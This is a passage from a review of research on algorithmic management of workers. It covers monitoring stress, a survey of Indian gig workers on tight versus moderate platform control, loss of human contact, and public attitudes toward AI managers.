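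Close monitoring seems stressful. Three recent reviews that pooled earlier studies found that automated monitoring raised stress but did not consistently improve performance, although few of those studies followed workers over time. Replacing the software with a supervisor who checked the same data every minute would probably not reduce the stress much. Union bargaining over which data a company may collect addresses this problem more directly than a rule requiring a human manager would.

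However, being managed by a machine may itself affect how people work. An online experiment varied how strictly participants were controlled and whether a person or an algorithm chose the level of control. Control improved their performance when a person had chosen it, but not when an algorithm had. This is roughly the opposite of the Alibaba result, perhaps because the algorithm there assigned pickers work that somebody had to do, while this one restricted people.

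Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues (2025), in *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, tested whether effects change direction as control gets tighter. They surveyed 464 Indian gig workers in food delivery, ride-hailing and parcel delivery. Support from the platform, such as training and fair pay, can make workers feel they have a lasting relationship with it, and the researchers estimated how much this feeling improved their performance. The estimated effect was 0.088 where control was loose, 0.041 where it was moderate and 0.092 where it was tight. The feeling's benefit to wellbeing was about the same at all three levels.

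The researchers call the weak point a "murky middle". They argue that moderate control confuses workers, while strict rules can work well if they are clear and workers can challenge mistakes. This resembles Donoghue's argument that workers need to foresee the results of their choices. But the survey cannot confirm this explanation, because it measured how tight the control was and not how clear the rules were. It also surveyed each worker only once. And because it estimated the benefits of support, it does not show how much strain the control itself caused, so a platform could not use it to defend tight control as harmless.

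Some losses come from having less contact with people. After the AI system arrived, one worker told Lee and colleagues, "I miss the connections I had with managers or even other workers". Workers had used conversations with them to ask questions, negotiate exceptions and learn how the workplace ran. In five preregistered studies, Christoph Fuchs and co-authors found that algorithmic management made people less likely to help others because they came to see other people more as objects. The effect also appeared when algorithms shared the work with human managers, so adding a human supervisor may not remove it. It depended on which management task the algorithm performed, which leaves employers some room to limit it by choosing which tasks to automate.

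### What people say they want

Dong and colleagues (2024) surveyed 488 people in the UK and found that 66 per cent disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. About half as many disapproved of AI assistants or co-workers. Yet the same researchers found no such aversion to AI managers among the workers they hired online. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes this as a gap between attitudes and behaviour.

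People who imagine having an AI manager may expect to dislike it more than they would, because people are often poor at predicting their feelings and much of what they have read about AI managers is negative. Surveys of workers who already have one can be too positive, because those who hated it may have left and those who stayed may fear that their employer will see their answers. Some workers also stay despite disliking it, like the Andon Market employee who needed the job.

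Jago and colleagues came closer to testing what people would choose. They asked roughly 200 American adults without full-time jobs whether they would like to see real vacancies with a human manager or with an algorithm. Fifty-one per cent chose the algorithm, even though the group expected such jobs to carry less status. The study took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people wanted remote work, and some participants may just have been curious. Looking at a vacancy is also a much smaller commitment than taking the job.

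In the UK survey, Dong and colleagues measured how closely each belief correlated with accepting AI managers, on a scale from −1 to 1. The beliefs that an AI manager would take away people's autonomy, leave them no channel to appeal and disrespect them scored −0.46, −0.43 and −0.40 respectively. The belief that it would be competent scored only 0.15. An employer who responds by showing that the software is accurate therefore leaves the stronger worries unaddressed. The employer could do more about the worry over appeals, without removing the software, by giving a person the time and power to overturn its decisions.
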